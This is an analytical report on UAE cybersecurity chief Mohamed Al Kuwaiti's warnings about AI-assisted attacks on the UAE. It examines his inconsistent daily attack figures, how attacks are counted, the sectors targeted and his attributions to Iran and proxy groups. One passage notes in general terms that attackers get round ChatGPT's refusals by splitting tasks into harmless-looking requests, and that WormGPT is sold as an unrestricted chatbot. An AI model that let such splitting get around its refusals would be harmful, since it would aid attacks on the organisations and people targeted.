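# Mohamed Al Kuwaiti's warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks on the UAE

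## Who Al Kuwaiti is and what he says AI does for attackers

Mohamed Al Kuwaiti heads cybersecurity for the government of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and chairs its Cyber Security Council, the federal body for cybersecurity policy and national cyber defence. Since at least 2025 he has warned in speeches and interviews that attackers use artificial intelligence (AI) against the country. Alongside these warnings he has cited daily attack counts, which reached 800,000 in 2026. His warnings grew sharper after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. He blames Iran, which lies across the Gulf from the UAE, for many of the attacks.

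The Cabinet appointed him in 2020 to a post with legal authority over every aspect of securing the country's cyberspace, according to the World Economic Forum's biographical page, *Mohamed Al Kuwaiti*. *H.E Mohammed Hamad Al Kuwaiti*, a profile by the Abu Dhabi think tank Trends Research and Advisory, dates the appointment to July of that year and lists him as an adviser to the Supreme Council for National Security. He holds a doctorate in computer engineering and network security from George Washington University. He began his career as a military attaché at the UAE embassy in Washington, then held technical posts at the Ministry of Interior, and joined the National Electronic Security Authority in 2013.

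He is therefore both the source of the attack figures and the official responsible for the defence. He does have access to attack data. He told the government's annual meetings in November 2026 that all sectors connect to a national cybersecurity centre that helps locate attacks, count them and identify their targets, as Al Bayan reported in *محمد الكويتي* (2026). But he also has a stake in the figures, since a high count of attacks helps justify the council's work and a high count of blocked attacks makes that work look successful. His statements are not independent evidence about the threat or the defence, though they may still be accurate.

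### The kinds of attack

Most of the types of attack he describes are older than today's AI tools. The types below come from two reports of his remarks, Khaleej Times' *Iran 'weaponises ChatGPT' as cyberattacks on UAE triple to 600,000* (2026) and Ata's August 2026 article *600,000 attacks a day*.

- A distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack floods a service with traffic from many machines so that real users cannot reach it.
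- Phishing messages trick people into giving up passwords or opening malicious links.
- Malware is any software that somebody writes to do harm, including ransomware and wipers.
- Ransomware encrypts a victim's files, and its operators demand payment to restore them.
- A wiper erases data instead of stealing it or holding it for ransom.
- In a data breach an intruder gets at private information, and in a data leak that information gets out.
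- Defacement means breaking into a website and changing what it shows.
- A zero-day attack exploits a software flaw before the maker has released a fix.
- A supply-chain attack reaches its target through a supplier, such as a company whose software the target runs.

Port scans are on neither list. A port scan is an automated check of which services on a computer can be reached from the internet. These scans are easy to run, constant and usually harmless in themselves, and the daily totals may well include them.

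### How his warnings developed

In 2024, Al Kuwaiti called AI a "game-changer" for spotting threats early (Virgin Radio Dubai, *AI a 'game-changer' in tackling cyberattacks*). By April 2025, he was also describing its harms. On a visit to Washington, he cited a national report that found "a sharp increase in AI-powered attacks", including very realistic phishing and deepfakes (AI-made images, audio or video of real people). He also acknowledged that AI makes it easier for people to get into cybercrime, according to Combs (2025) in *UAE can become exporter of cyber security talent, senior official says*.

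A month later he said that AI makes attacks more complicated and harder to spot, the claim he has repeated most often since. In May 2025 he said, "As we use AI for protection, others use AI for attack", according to Khaleej Times' *UAE works 'day and night' to fight off 200,000 daily cyberattacks* (2025). In the same remarks he said phishing was still one of the major types of attack because it starts with a human being, "the weakest link". At this point he was describing AI as something that made familiar attacks worse.

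The war changed his tone. On the Sharjah Broadcasting Authority's Maraya podcast, which Khaleej Times reported on 1 April 2026, he said that the use of AI in cyber warfare was "previously non-existent" and now "widespread". He named two tools, ChatGPT and WormGPT. ChatGPT, OpenAI's general-purpose chatbot, refuses many requests for help with attacks, so an attacker has to get round the refusals or split the work into requests that look harmless. Sellers began advertising WormGPT on hacking forums in 2023 as a chatbot without such limits, for writing phishing messages and malware.

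"Previously non-existent" cannot be right if it covers all hostile use of AI, because Al Kuwaiti had reported a sharp increase in AI-powered attacks a year earlier. He may have meant only cyber warfare in the narrow sense of attacks by or for a state, not crime. Even so, the claim seems inconsistent with his speech to a telecoms industry summit, which Khaleej Times covered in the same article. He said there that methods had changed only slightly from those before the conflict, and he counted AI among the changes. The summit statement is more cautious and fits his earlier statements better.

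In September 2026 he told the Hili Forum in Abu Dhabi that, with AI, it has become hard in some attacks to tell whether the source is a state, an organisation, an individual or even a whole community, as Al Bayan reported in *محمد الكويتي* (2026). He made his broadest claims in November, when he told a media forum in Ajman that AI now serves all three kinds of threat he distinguishes: cybercrime, extremist content that targets national loyalty, and cyber and hybrid warfare. Al Bayan's *محمد الكويتي* (2026), published on 19 November, reports uses ranging from developing attacks and exploiting flaws to producing rumours and deepfakes. Ali's *UAE uncovers 40 terrorist groups as hackers target homes and critical infrastructure*, published the same day, quotes him as saying that AI has become "the attacker, the adviser, the operator and the designer".

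### Where in an attack AI is supposed to help

Al Kuwaiti says attackers use AI at nearly every stage of a typical attack on an organisation. He gave his fullest list of these uses in remarks to the newspaper Emarat Al Youm, which Ata's *UAE faces up to 700,000 cyberattacks a day amid regional tensions* relayed in English. He called AI a core component of modern cyber warfare, no longer just a supporting tool, and said it makes operations faster, more convincing and cheaper.

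Attackers start with reconnaissance, trying to learn from the outside who works at a target, which suppliers it uses, what software it runs and which of its machines can be reached from the internet. People did all this before AI, but it takes hours of reading and sorting that a language model can do quickly, so AI mostly saves labour at this stage.

Next the attacker looks for a way in. In the spring Al Kuwaiti spoke of hackers using AI to find vulnerabilities in the country's infrastructure, and in November he spoke of previously unknown ones. The November claim is stronger because an unknown flaw works even against defenders who install every available fix. Ali's report gives no example of an unknown flaw that attackers found with AI in the UAE.

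AI's help to attackers is easiest to see in phishing. Clumsy grammar used to give many phishing messages away. Al Kuwaiti said in the podcast that hackers now use AI to write them almost flawlessly and tie them to current events, and that their links can install ransomware or wipers. With a language model, attackers also don't need to know Arabic or English well. Al Kuwaiti says more than 85% of cyber threats begin with a mistaken click by an ordinary user (Iqbal, *UAE's first line of cyber defence is 'the community,' says Al Kuwaiti*). If he is right, better phishing text alone would matter a lot, even without any other technical breakthrough.

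Al Kuwaiti says that hackers use AI to write malicious code. His most serious example is the wiper, malware that erases data, and he asked listeners to imagine one inside the national population registry or a hospital database. *Iran Deploys ChatGPT in Growing Cyber Offensive Against UAE, Says Official*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, quotes him as saying that "complex, AI-driven wiper attacks" had hit private institutions and reached even their backup servers. Wipers are so dangerous when they reach backups because an organisation with intact copies can restore what it has lost.

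"AI-driven" is vague, however. It could mean that a chatbot wrote some of the code, that AI helped choose the victims, or that software steered the intrusion as it happened. The council's own announcements are also vague. In one, summarised in SC Media's *AI-exploiting cyberattacks thwarted by UAE*, the council reported foiling AI-enabled attempts at network intrusion, ransomware and phishing. Officials called the AI tools a notable escalation in tactics, but the council gave no further details.

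Much of what Al Kuwaiti counts as a cyber threat, such as deepfakes and disinformation, targets the public more than computers. "It's no longer [a case of] seeing is believing," he told Christou (2025, *'Seeing isn't believing any more'*) at a Dubai technology fair, where he argued for teaching people to recognise AI scams. He has since given this stage more weight. He told the Arab Media Summit in September 2026 that paralysed systems can recover, but that he was more worried by what he called the paralysis of ideas, meaning propaganda that works on people's loyalties and values and can end in loss of life.

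His newest example is the AI agent, a program built on a language model that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision. In November he said attackers had tried to use agents to infiltrate institutions, sometimes under fake digital identities that make the attacks harder to trace.

### More attacks, better attacks, less human direction

Al Kuwaiti tends to run three claims together, and each would need different evidence.

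He suggests that AI leads to more attacks. This is reasonable, since if attacking takes less skill and money, more people can do it and each can try more often. But the steepest rise in his counts came with a war, which would have brought more attacks with or without AI, so the totals alone don't show how much of the increase is due to AI.

He also says that AI makes attacks more convincing, more complex and harder to detect. A rising count of attacks is weak evidence for this, because the council can count only the attacks its systems detect, and those that had become harder to detect would tend to be missing from the total. Measures of how well attacks succeed would be stronger evidence, such as the share of staff who click on a phishing link in a drill or the time an intruder spends inside a network before anyone notices.

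The claim that attacks now run with less human direction is the newest and the least developed. Calling AI an "attacker" or an "operator", rather than an "adviser" or a "designer", suggests that people have handed the work over to it instead of making every decision themselves. Al Kuwaiti's remark about agents also suggests this, but he was describing attempts, and he did not say how far any of them got or how much the agents did unaided. Ali also reports that Iranian-linked networks kept operating through internet cuts in Iran by relying on "autonomous systems" developed over several years. Those systems need not involve AI, since ordinary scheduled programs on rented servers abroad would also keep running.

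His case is strongest on better attacks, and within that on phishing, where he can say what changed and how it helps the attacker.

### What he expects AI to do for defenders

Despite his warnings, Al Kuwaiti forecast at the Billington Cybersecurity Summit in Washington in September 2025 that in five years AI would help cybersecurity workers more than criminals. He based this on the hope that AI will let defenders, who now mostly react to attacks, detect them before they happen. In practice, that probably means spotting preparations such as probing, test logins and newly registered fake websites. *AI will help cybersecurity experts more than criminals, senior UAE official says* (Combs, 2025) contrasts his forecast with reports that AI would lower the skill needed for cybercrime in the near term. The two are compatible, since attackers could benefit before defenders do.

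He told that audience about a zero-day attack that the UAE had stopped before it did damage, after a partner company gave the first alert. The example is a good argument for partnerships, but we learn little about AI from it.

He says the council already uses AI widely. In April 2025 he described agents that automate a broad range of defensive tasks, partly to make up for a shortage of trained people. In October 2026 he recommended AI for protecting financial oversight systems, according to Al Bayan's *محمد الكويتي يؤكد أهمية الذكاء الاصطناعي في حماية منظومة الرقابة المالية* (2026). The following month he said the council relies on AI for monitoring, neutralising, response and deterrence. He still put people first and technology second. That ordering is a little hard to reconcile with the forecast, because if most attacks start with somebody's click, better detection covers only part of the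 problem.

His enthusiasm for AI also extends well beyond security. The World Economic Forum's *'AI is a new oil'* (2025) uses his phrase as its headline, and in September 2026 he spoke of the UAE's ambition to become an "AI nation". His message has been that AI is manageable, and a country with that ambition needs it to look that way.

In the same month, Al Kuwaiti said that the positive *musharakat* of AI exceed 95%, according to the subheading of *الكويتي*, a report in Emarat Al Youm by Khalil (2026). The Arabic word can mean contributions, participation or posts on social media. He was speaking in a session on the media and "fifth-generation" warfare, where he discussed AI tools for answering rumours, so the figure may describe online content. Its meaning is too uncertain to support the claim that 95% of all AI use does good.

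### "100 per cent secure"

Al Kuwaiti's claims about cyber defence have also varied. In February 2025 he said that the national system could predict and counter most attacks before they occur, according to Aletihad's *50,000 electronic attacks countered daily by UAE Cybersecurity Council* (2025). In Washington that September he said that "100 per cent security" is possible for those who design their systems properly and use the right AI. By April 2026 he had dropped that condition and said, "Our cyber space is 100 per cent secure."

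The Khaleej Times article with this last quotation also reports his warning that some attacks were sophisticated enough to reach backup systems. It adds that some sectors, financial services in particular, recovered within 24 hours and in some cases emerged stronger. Taking up to a day to recover still means some disruption, and a wiper that reaches the backups has already got through several layers of defence.

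Two readings would reconcile the statements. "Our cyber space" may mean government systems and essential national services, which would exclude the private institutions hit by wipers. Or "secure" may mean resilient, so that attacks sometimes succeed but the country restores what they damage. The second reading fits better with his talk of using AI for "protection, deterrence and recovery", because a defence that nobody could breach would not need recovery. It fits less well with his August 2026 statement, reported by Ata, that the authorities can intercept attacks without disruption to services, residents or businesses.

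## The daily attack figures and what they count

Al Kuwaiti usually gives his daily figures in short conference remarks, which the state news agency WAM or a newspaper then reports. In 2023 he said that the council and its partners were deterring more than 50,000 attacks a day on "strategic national sectors", according to Al Jundi's *UAE deters up to 50,000 cyberattacks per day* (2023). Dark Reading's *UAE Government Cyber Chief* (2024) reported that in January 2024 he gave the same number for the public sector alone and added that the private sector might face two or three times as many.

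A year later, the council put attacks on strategic sectors above 200,000 a day, according to Aletihad's *Cyber Security announces countering 200,000 cyberattacks daily from terrorist groups* (2025). That is about four times the earlier figure, but a wider count could explain much or all of the rise. If the public sector faced 50,000 attacks a day in January 2024 and the private sector two or three times that, the country as a whole already faced 150,000 to 200,000.

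In autumn 2025 Al Kuwaiti gave a lower figure of nearly 150,000 attacks a day, which he said could more than double in times of tension (Ata, *UAE faces nearly 150,000 cyberattacks everyday*). The following February he said that the national total could exceed 200,000 attempts a day. He also said that defenders had blocked 90,000 attacks on the World Governments Summit's networks (Ata, *UAE cyber systems block 90,000 attacks on World Governments Summit*, 2026). Two weeks later he put the national total at "over 90,000 to 200,000" a day (Aletihad, *71.4% of cyber threats targeting UAE state-sponsored*, 2026). The lower end of that range may be the summit figure, repeated by mistake.

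The highest figure, 800,000 attacks a day, comes from a public awareness session in Fujairah, one of the seven emirates. The Filipino Times covered the session in *UAE faces 800,000 daily cyberattacks amid rising ai-driven threats*. The session had taken place by 30 April 2026, when Al Sheri (2026) repeated the figure in *UAE Cyberattacks Reached 800,000 Attacks Per Day*. Rasheed, in *UAE faces over 800,000 cyberattacks daily*, dates a council announcement of more than 800,000 to May, so the council probably repeated the number after the session.

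In August Al Kuwaiti again gave a daily figure of 600,000, in an interview for Al Bayan's *الإمارات تتعامل مع 416 هجمة سيبرانية كل ثانية* (2026). The September figures come from Khalil's report on the Arab Media Summit, The National's *Iran's IRGC behind 'many' cyber attacks on UAE, says security chief* (2026) and Dubai Eye 103.8's *UAE thwarts cyberattacks from Iran amid regional disruptions* (2026). Rasheed's article of 10 October has the latest published daily figure, but it only repeats the one from the spring. Neither Al Bayan nor Ali mentioned a daily total in their coverage of Al Kuwaiti's November speeches.

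| Date | Daily figure | Occasion | Wording | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Over 50,000 | Oracle event, Abu Dhabi | "cyberattacks" on strategic sectors | Al Jundi |
| January 2024 | About 50,000 | Summit in Dubai | "cyberattack efforts", public sector only | Dark Reading |
| 20 January 2025 | Over 200,000 | Council statement | "cyberattacks" on strategic sectors, "effectively countered" | Aletihad |
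| 17 February 2025 | Over 50,000 | Remarks to WAM | "average daily cyberattacks on key sectors" | Aletihad |
| 14 May 2025 | 200,000 | Press remarks | "an average of 200,000 cyberattacks each day" | Khaleej Times |
| Autumn 2025 | Nearly 150,000 | Global Future Councils meetings, Dubai | "cyberattacks every day" | Ata |
| 3 February 2026 | Over 200,000 | Finance ministry session | "can exceed 200,000 attempts a day" | Ata |
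| 18 February 2026 | 90,000 to 200,000 | Remarks to WAM | "breach attempts", all "thwarted" | Aletihad |
| Spring 2026 | 500,000 to 700,000 | Remarks to Emarat Al Youm | "cyberattacks daily" | Ata |
| 1 April 2026 | About 600,000 | Telecoms summit | "now we are at about 600,000 attacks" | Khaleej Times |
| By 30 April 2026 | About 800,000 | Public session, Fujairah | "cyberattacks daily, even during relatively calm periods" | The Filipino Times |
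| May 2026 | Over 800,000 | Council announcement | "cyberattacks daily in recent months" | Rasheed |
| 11 August 2026 | 600,000 | Newspaper interview | Cyberattacks, all repelled (from Arabic) | Al Bayan |
| Before 16 September 2026 | 600,000 to 800,000 | Radio interview | "average cyberattacks daily" since 28 February | Dubai Eye 103.8 |
| 15 September 2026 | Over 640,000 | Arab Media Summit | Attacks repelled in one day (from Arabic) | Khalil |

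### Where the series does not fit together

Changes of scope do not explain all the differences between the figures. In February 2025, four weeks after the council's statement about 200,000 attacks, Al Kuwaiti said that attacks on key sectors exceeded 50,000 a day. Both statements were about strategic or key sectors. Few people would describe 200,000 attacks as more than 50,000, though that is literally true, and he may have repeated the older number out of habit.

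A total from 2023 fits even less well. Al Shouk (2023), in *UAE has thwarted 71 million cyber attacks this year, authorities say*, quotes him as saying that the country deterred more than 71 million attacks in the first three quarters of that year. That is about 260,000 a day, five times the figure he gave in May 2023 and more than the average he gave in May 2025. If the 2023 total and the 2025 average measured the same thing, attacks fell over those two years. In 2024, Dubai Eye 103.8 reported 71 million as the total for the first quarter of 2024. That would be about 780,000 attacks a day, close to the wartime peak but two years before the war. Most likely somebody misdated the 2023 total.

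Al Kuwaiti says that attacks tripled after the war began, from 200,000 to 600,000 a day. The rise is fourfold if measured from the autumn 2025 figure of 150,000, and nearly sevenfold if measured from 90,000, the bottom of the range he gave ten days before the war. The tripling is still the best-supported change in the series, because he gave both numbers together and presumably counted attacks the same way before and after.

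The figure of 800,000 attacks a day "even during relatively calm periods" is harder to interpret. If he meant peacetime, it contradicts his own pre-war averages and leaves little increase to attribute to the war. He may have meant quieter spells after the war began, but then busier days should have exceeded 800,000, and the single day he chose to mention in September had 640,000.

The National dates the 640,000 attacks to Tuesday 15 September, but Al Kuwaiti gave the number at the summit that same day, when the day's count could not have been complete. He may have been talking about the day before. Either way, one day's total does not show whether the average was rising or falling.

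### What one attack can be

In January 2024 Al Kuwaiti said the threats ranged from port scans and phishing emails to DDoS attacks and ransomware. If the count treats them all alike, a harmless scan adds as much to the total as a ransomware attack on a hospital. The WAM statements and news reports that give the figures do not define an attack or explain how attacks are counted, although the council may do so in its own documents. In May 2025 Khaleej Times offered its own definition of an attack as a malicious attempt to take control of computer systems without authorisation, which would exclude port scans and most DDoS attacks.

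The council came closest to explaining the total in its January 2025 statement, which Aletihad published. It divided the attacks as follows:

- incorrect configurations, 27%
- malware, 22%
- scanning and login attempts, 15%
- unauthorised access, 15%
- illegal activities and web attacks, 11%
- phishing, 10%

The largest category is incorrect configuration, which is a defender's mistake, such as leaving a database open to the internet, rather than a type of attack. Such a mistake can go unnoticed for months without anyone exploiting it. The council may have meant attacks that exploited these mistakes, or its systems may log mistakes and attacks together. The same statement also lists the most dangerous methods, with shares that add up to 118%, so either those categories overlap or some of the percentages are wrong.

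Totals this large probably come from automatic logs. UAE Government's *Cyber safety* describes one example on the federal government's network, where a monitoring centre runs security information and event management software. Such software collects records from firewalls, mail filters and other tools, and flags the suspicious ones as "security events". The total depends on what the operators count as one event.

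If a program scans 100 ports on each of 2,000 government computers, a firewall that logs every probe will record 200,000 events, which equals Al Kuwaiti's daily figure for May 2025. The same scan counts as 2,000 events if the operators count one per computer, or as a single event if they group the probes by source.

Phishing attempts can be counted the same way. A criminal who sends the same email to 5,000 employees at 20 companies has run one campaign against 20 organisations, but mail filters may log 5,000 events. The criminal could triple that number by using a longer address list, without new skills or AI.

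A hacker claimed to have broken into Oracle Cloud, a service that many organisations use, and Al Kuwaiti said that 634 of the organisations probably affected were in the UAE. The Fast Company Middle East headline *UAE’s cybersecurity systems repel 634 attacks on public and private sectors* presented this one claimed breach as 634 attacks. MEED, a Middle East business publication, also changed the unit when it described the council's 200,000 daily attacks as "incidents", a word that usually implies something more serious than a logged probe.

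Ukraine's State Cyber Protection Centre avoids this confusion by reporting each stage of the count separately. In the third quarter of 2023, its detection system flagged 1.5 million suspicious events, further filtering left 12,000 critical ones, and analysts handled 355 incidents, or about one for every 4,200 suspicious events, according to SCPC's *Q3 2023 Report* (2023). Any of the three numbers would have been true, but each would have given readers a very different idea of the danger. The unit matters just as much in the UAE, where Mastercard's *UAE Threat Landscape* counts just over 17,000 attacks in all of 2025, less than a tenth of what Al Kuwaiti reported for an average day that May.

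The total can also grow because the council sees more. In February 2025 Al Kuwaiti said the national operations centre was connected to vital sectors such as electricity, water, health and banking. By November 2026 he was saying all sectors were connected to it. If the council added organisations in between, their logs would have raised the count even if attackers' behaviour had not changed. More sensitive detection tools would have the same effect.

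None of these figures separates attacks that use AI from those that don't. Al Kuwaiti told Al Bayan in August that the 600,000 daily attacks varied in their use of AI, but the newspaper didn't report what share used it.

### Attempts and confirmed incidents

In his remarks of 18 February 2026, Al Kuwaiti also gave a much smaller figure of 128 confirmed incidents since the start of the year, including ransomware attacks, government breaches and data leaks. That is between two and three incidents a day over 49 days.

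At 90,000 attempts a day, attackers would have made 4.41 million in that time, with one confirmed incident for about every 34,000 attempts. At 200,000 a day, they would have made 9.8 million, with one confirmed incident for about every 77,000. Either way, almost none of the attempts the council counts become confirmed incidents. The ratio cannot be calculated for the war months because the later daily figures came without a matching incident total.

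The two numbers may also come from different kinds of monitoring, so their ratio shouldn't be read as the attackers' success rate. Al Kuwaiti said that attackers coordinated 49.2% of tracked incidents through the messaging app Telegram, 40.6% through the open web and 10.2% through the dark web. Those shares match 63, 52 and 13 incidents, which add up to exactly 128, so the council apparently identified a channel for every incident on its list. A firewall log would not normally show where attackers had coordinated, but monitoring hackers' channels and forums would, and the council may have compiled much of the list that way. If so, the list would tend to miss intruders who kept quiet, such as spies, and could include boasts about minor break-ins.

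In the same remarks, he said that defenders had thwarted every attempt, with no effect on services or data security. This is hard to reconcile with confirmed data leaks, unless "thwarted" includes attacks that defenders contained after they had begun.

One case from September suggests that he does use such words this broadly. According to Khalil (2026), in *مخترق يتصل برئيس "الأمن السيبراني" ويطلب 5 ملايين دولار*, a hacker broke into the systems and data of a private company that supports a government sector, then phoned Al Kuwaiti to demand $5 million. In his report the next day, Khalil wrote that defenders had handled the attack with complete efficiency and protected the data. Totals of "blocked" or "repelled" attacks may therefore include some in which the attacker got inside.

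### Seven a second, not 416

In August 2026, a Gulf News headline on Ata's article mistakenly said that the UAE was stopping 416 cyberattacks every second. That would be about 36 million a day, 60 times the 600,000 given in the article. The correct conversion is 25,000 an hour, about 417 a minute or about seven a second.

The mistake was already in the Al Bayan interview that Ata cited, in both the headline and the text, where the figure is 416.6 a second. The newspaper attributes the number to Al Kuwaiti, but its wording doesn't make clear whether he calculated it or the reporter added it. Somebody evidently divided the hourly figure by 60 and wrote "second" instead of "minute".

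## The sectors and attackers he names

Al Kuwaiti gave his most detailed breakdown of targets and attack types on 18 February 2026, ten days before the war began. The shares below come from Khaleej Times' *Over 70% of cyber threats targeting UAE are state-sponsored, authority says* (2026). The right-hand column gives an inferred count, the whole number of incidents that best fits each share if the total is the 128 confirmed incidents he announced in the same remarks.

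| Type of attack | Share | Incidents out of 128 |
|---|---|---|
| Defacement | 38.3% | 49 |
| Data leak | 25.8% | 33 |
| Data breach | 13.3% | 17 |
| Initial access | 10.2% | 13 |
| Ransomware | 7.8% | 10 |
| DDoS | 4.7% | 6 |

| Sector | Share | Incidents out of 128 |
|---|---|---|
| Government administration | 9.4% | 12 |
| Financial services and banking | 9.3% | 12 |
| Real estate | 5.5% | 7 |
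| Construction and engineering | 4.7% | 6 |
| Professional services; transport and logistics | 3.9% each | 5 each |
| Hospitality and tourism; education; marketing and advertising | 3.1% each | 4 each |
| Luxury goods and jewellery; architecture and planning; management consulting | 2.3% each | 3 each |

The six types of attack add up to 128. One of them, "initial access", means that an intruder has gained access to a network, which criminals often sell to others. The percentages almost certainly describe the confirmed incidents and not the daily attempts, because all of them except finance match a whole number of incidents out of 128. For finance, 12 out of 128 is 9.375%, which rounds to 9.4%, but somebody probably cut off the last digits instead of rounding. In that case, government and finance tied for first place.

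The numbers behind the ranking are therefore small. Jewellery made the list with three incidents, and the named sectors account for only 68 of the 128 incidents. Defacements and leaks, which attackers usually want people to see, make up almost two thirds of the total.

In January 2025 the council put government's share much higher, at 30%, with finance and education at 7% each and technology, aviation and hospitals at 4% each, according to Aletihad. But those were shares of daily attacks, so the difference doesn't show that attackers had lost interest in government by 2026. Government networks may attract many probes that fail, or the council may monitor them more closely than private ones.

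The February attack types do not include deepfakes. Al Kuwaiti said there was no official figure for deepfake cases related to the UAE, though fabricated videos increasingly showed public figures promoting frauds or announcing false decisions. He said misleading content particularly targeted finance, the economy and banking, so the 12 incidents in finance probably understate what that sector faces.

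### Targets during the war

On 1 April 2026 Al Kuwaiti showed the telecoms summit a slide of targeted industries, Khaleej Times reported. Government administration was attacked the most. The slide also listed online retail, IT, events, the car industry, construction, jewellery and other luxury goods, and oil and gas. Construction and jewellery were also on his February list, so he may have drawn both lists from the same kind of incident tracking.

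By September his ranking of the sectors had changed. In an interview published on 3 September, he told Dubai Eye 103.8 that energy had been the most targeted sector during the conflict, followed by government and then finance. Attackers may have turned to energy after April, or he may have been ranking the sectors by the severity of attacks rather than their number.

Government was also the most attacked sector across the region, with 25% of attacks between April 2025 and March 2026, followed by industry with 15% and retail with 10%, according to *Cyber threats in the Middle East* by the security firm Positive Technologies. DDoS made up 42% of successful attacks in the firm's regional data, but 4.7% of confirmed incidents in the council's UAE data. Timing may explain much of this difference, because the regional share of DDoS rose sharply in early 2026 and the council's list stops before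 the war.

In November Al Kuwaiti said attackers had tried to use wipers against electricity and water networks, desalination plants, education and healthcare, Ali reported. *UAE cybersecurity chief on methods Iran used to target nation during conflict* (Al Shouk, 2026) presented the wipers as an Iranian method. Al Kuwaiti's February list of sectors does not include electricity, water or healthcare. The two accounts are consistent because the February list covers the weeks before the war and he says defenders stopped the later attempts.

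After those failures, he said, the attackers turned to individuals. They tried to break into cameras in homes, on farms and in vehicles, then posted some footage on social media to frighten people and suggest large-scale breaches. Travellers received fake messages about their flights, meant to get them to transfer money or change their travel arrangements, according to Geo News' *UAE links cyber attacks to more than 40 terrorist groups* (2026).

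If the footage was real and came from the UAE, some of the attempts to break into cameras succeeded. Hacking a farm camera does far less damage than wiping a water network, but a short clip from the camera can alarm many people who can't check how widespread the problem is.

### Attackers before the war

In its January 2025 statement the council traced the attacks to "cyberterrorist groups across 14 countries" and said it had identified all of them. It named only BlackCat, which is an odd example of cyberterrorism because it is a ransomware gang that extorts money. The council blamed BlackCat for 51% of ransomware attacks. MEED overstated this, reporting that "many of the attacks" came from groups such as BlackCat. Malware of every kind made up 22% of attacks in the council's figures, so if the council counted ransomware as malware, BlackCat was behind at most about 11% of the total.

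The following month Al Kuwaiti said that "certain states" or terrorist organisations, which he did not name, often backed the attacks, according to Dubai Eye 103.8's *UAE counters 50,000 cyberattacks daily* (2025).

In February 2026, he said the council was tracking 21 hacking groups. Fifteen were state-backed advanced persistent threat (APT) groups, which are skilled and run long operations. Three were criminal, and three were hacktivist groups, which attack for a political cause. He said that about 66.7% of state-sponsored actors came from Asia and 14.3% from Europe, with the rest Middle Eastern or cross-regional. These shares match 14, three and four groups out of 21, so they seem to cover all the tracked groups, including those without state backing.

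He named no countries, as The National reported in *UAE foils AI powered terrorist cyberattacks on vital sectors* (2026). If the council counted Iran as Middle Eastern rather than Asian, at most four of the 21 groups were Iranian shortly before the war.

### State-backed groups and attacks for money

Fifteen out of 21 is 71.4%, but reports soon differed on what this figure measured. The state news agency's text, which Aletihad published, gives it as a share of "tracked threat actors", while the headlines in Aletihad and Khaleej Times gave it as a share of cyber threats. Combs (2026), in *Most digital and disinformation threats against UAE are state sponsored*, went further and wrote that states sponsored 71.4% of attacks. Al Kuwaiti did say that state-sponsored groups carried out a "significant proportion" of attacks, but he gave no figure.

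A share of groups can be very different from a share of attacks. If each of the 15 state-backed groups carried out two attacks in a month and each of the other six carried out 20, the state-backed groups would be 71.4% of the groups but would account for only 30 of the 150 attacks, or 20%. These attack counts are invented, but the pattern is realistic. A spy agency may spend months on one ministry, whereas a criminal gang tries many companies because most won't pay.

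The share of groups backed by states depends on which list the council uses. States back 15 of the 21 groups, but Al Kuwaiti also counted 60 hacktivist and cybercriminal actors. If the two lists don't overlap, states back 15 of 81 actors, or about 19%. If the 60 already include the six groups without state backing, the share is 15 of 75, or 20%.

The incident types fit this lower share better. Defacement is a typical hacktivist method, and most ransomware attackers want money. But states sometimes hide behind hacktivist names, so the type of attack is only a rough guide to who carried it out.

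The consultants Rahman and Subramoney (2026) seem to give a very different picture of the attackers in *UAE Trends and Developments*. They cite Microsoft data as showing that 52% of cyberattacks in the UAE are financially motivated, but this appears to be a worldwide figure that they relabelled. In its Digital Defense Report 2025, which covers July 2024 to June 2025, Microsoft (2025) found that more than half of attacks with known motives were for money and 4% were solely for espionage. It put the first share at 52% or more in a post of 16 October 2025, *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks*. In January 2026 Microsoft (2026) repeated the figure as a share of cyberattacks "worldwide".

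Microsoft's figure and Al Kuwaiti's can both be right, since Microsoft counted attacks around the world and he counted groups that the UAE tracks. Microsoft's figure also concerns motive, while his concerns state sponsorship, and a state can sponsor an attack for money, as North Korea does. Microsoft's percentages leave out attacks with unknown motives, which may include a good deal of careful spying.

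The UAE ranked ninth in the world in the first half of 2025 for how often attackers hit Microsoft's customers, with 2.0% of the total, according to Microsoft's *MDDR 2025 Government Executive Summary* (2025). It rose to sixth in the first half of 2026 and was second in the Middle East and Africa, according to Microsoft's 2026 report, as cited in Gulf News' *AI, identity attacks reshape cyber threats as UAE faces rising risks* (2026). The rise supports Al Kuwaiti's claim that the threat has grown, but the ranking does not separate states from criminals. Microsoft also has an interest in the matter, because it has agreed with the council to supply an AI security tool to government bodies.

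### Iran, its proxies and "terrorist organisations"

Outside evidence of Iranian attacks on the UAE predates the war. *Israel, UAE and US among top cyber targets for Iran* (Combs, 2025) reports that in October 2025 Microsoft listed the UAE among the countries Iran targeted most often, along with Israel, the United States and India. Israel accounted for more than half of the attempts. Microsoft also found that Iran had begun to target more shipping and logistics firms, possibly to gain the ability to disrupt commercial shipping. Iran's UN representatives said the country had not initiated cyber aggression against anyone and was itself a victim.

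Al Kuwaiti's attributions changed several times during 2026. On 1 April Khaleej Times reported him as saying that proxy groups often carried out the attacks instead of states acting directly. He said more than 40 "such groups and sympathisers" were believed to be involved, with much of the coordination on the dark web, which people reach through anonymising software. Six weeks earlier he had said that attackers coordinated only about a tenth of tracked incidents there, and almost half on Telegram. Either the attackers' habits changed with the war or he was using "dark web" loosely.

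Later that month, in Fujairah, he spoke of about 20 countries and over 40 organisations, and said that some of the groups had links to Iran, according to The Filipino Times. He counted these among 350 organised groups, 320 amateur hackers and 120 entities linked to malicious software. By September, The National reported, he was saying that Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) was behind "many" attacks and that Iran was a "main player", but he gave no number for Iran's attacks in his radio interview that month.

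In November he said the UAE had traced more than 40 terrorist organisations in a network spanning more than 20 countries. Ali reported that Al Kuwaiti singled out Iran and IRGC-linked networks as among those behind the threats. Geo News wrote more cautiously that he "alleged" they were among those responsible.

The 40 terrorist organisations Al Kuwaiti mentioned in November may well be the 40 organisations he mentioned in late April, since the number of countries is also about the same. They may also be the proxies and sympathisers he mentioned in April. If so, he was largely describing the same groups under a different label. The council had already used the terrorist label in January 2025, long before the war.

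The labels "proxy" and "terrorist" also mean different things. A proxy is a group that a state directs or supports, which investigators could show with payments, orders or shared servers. Calling a group terrorist is a claim about its aims or legal status, and the evidence might be an official designation or a record of violence. A group can fit both labels, and a sympathiser who defaces a website without instructions from anyone may fit neither.

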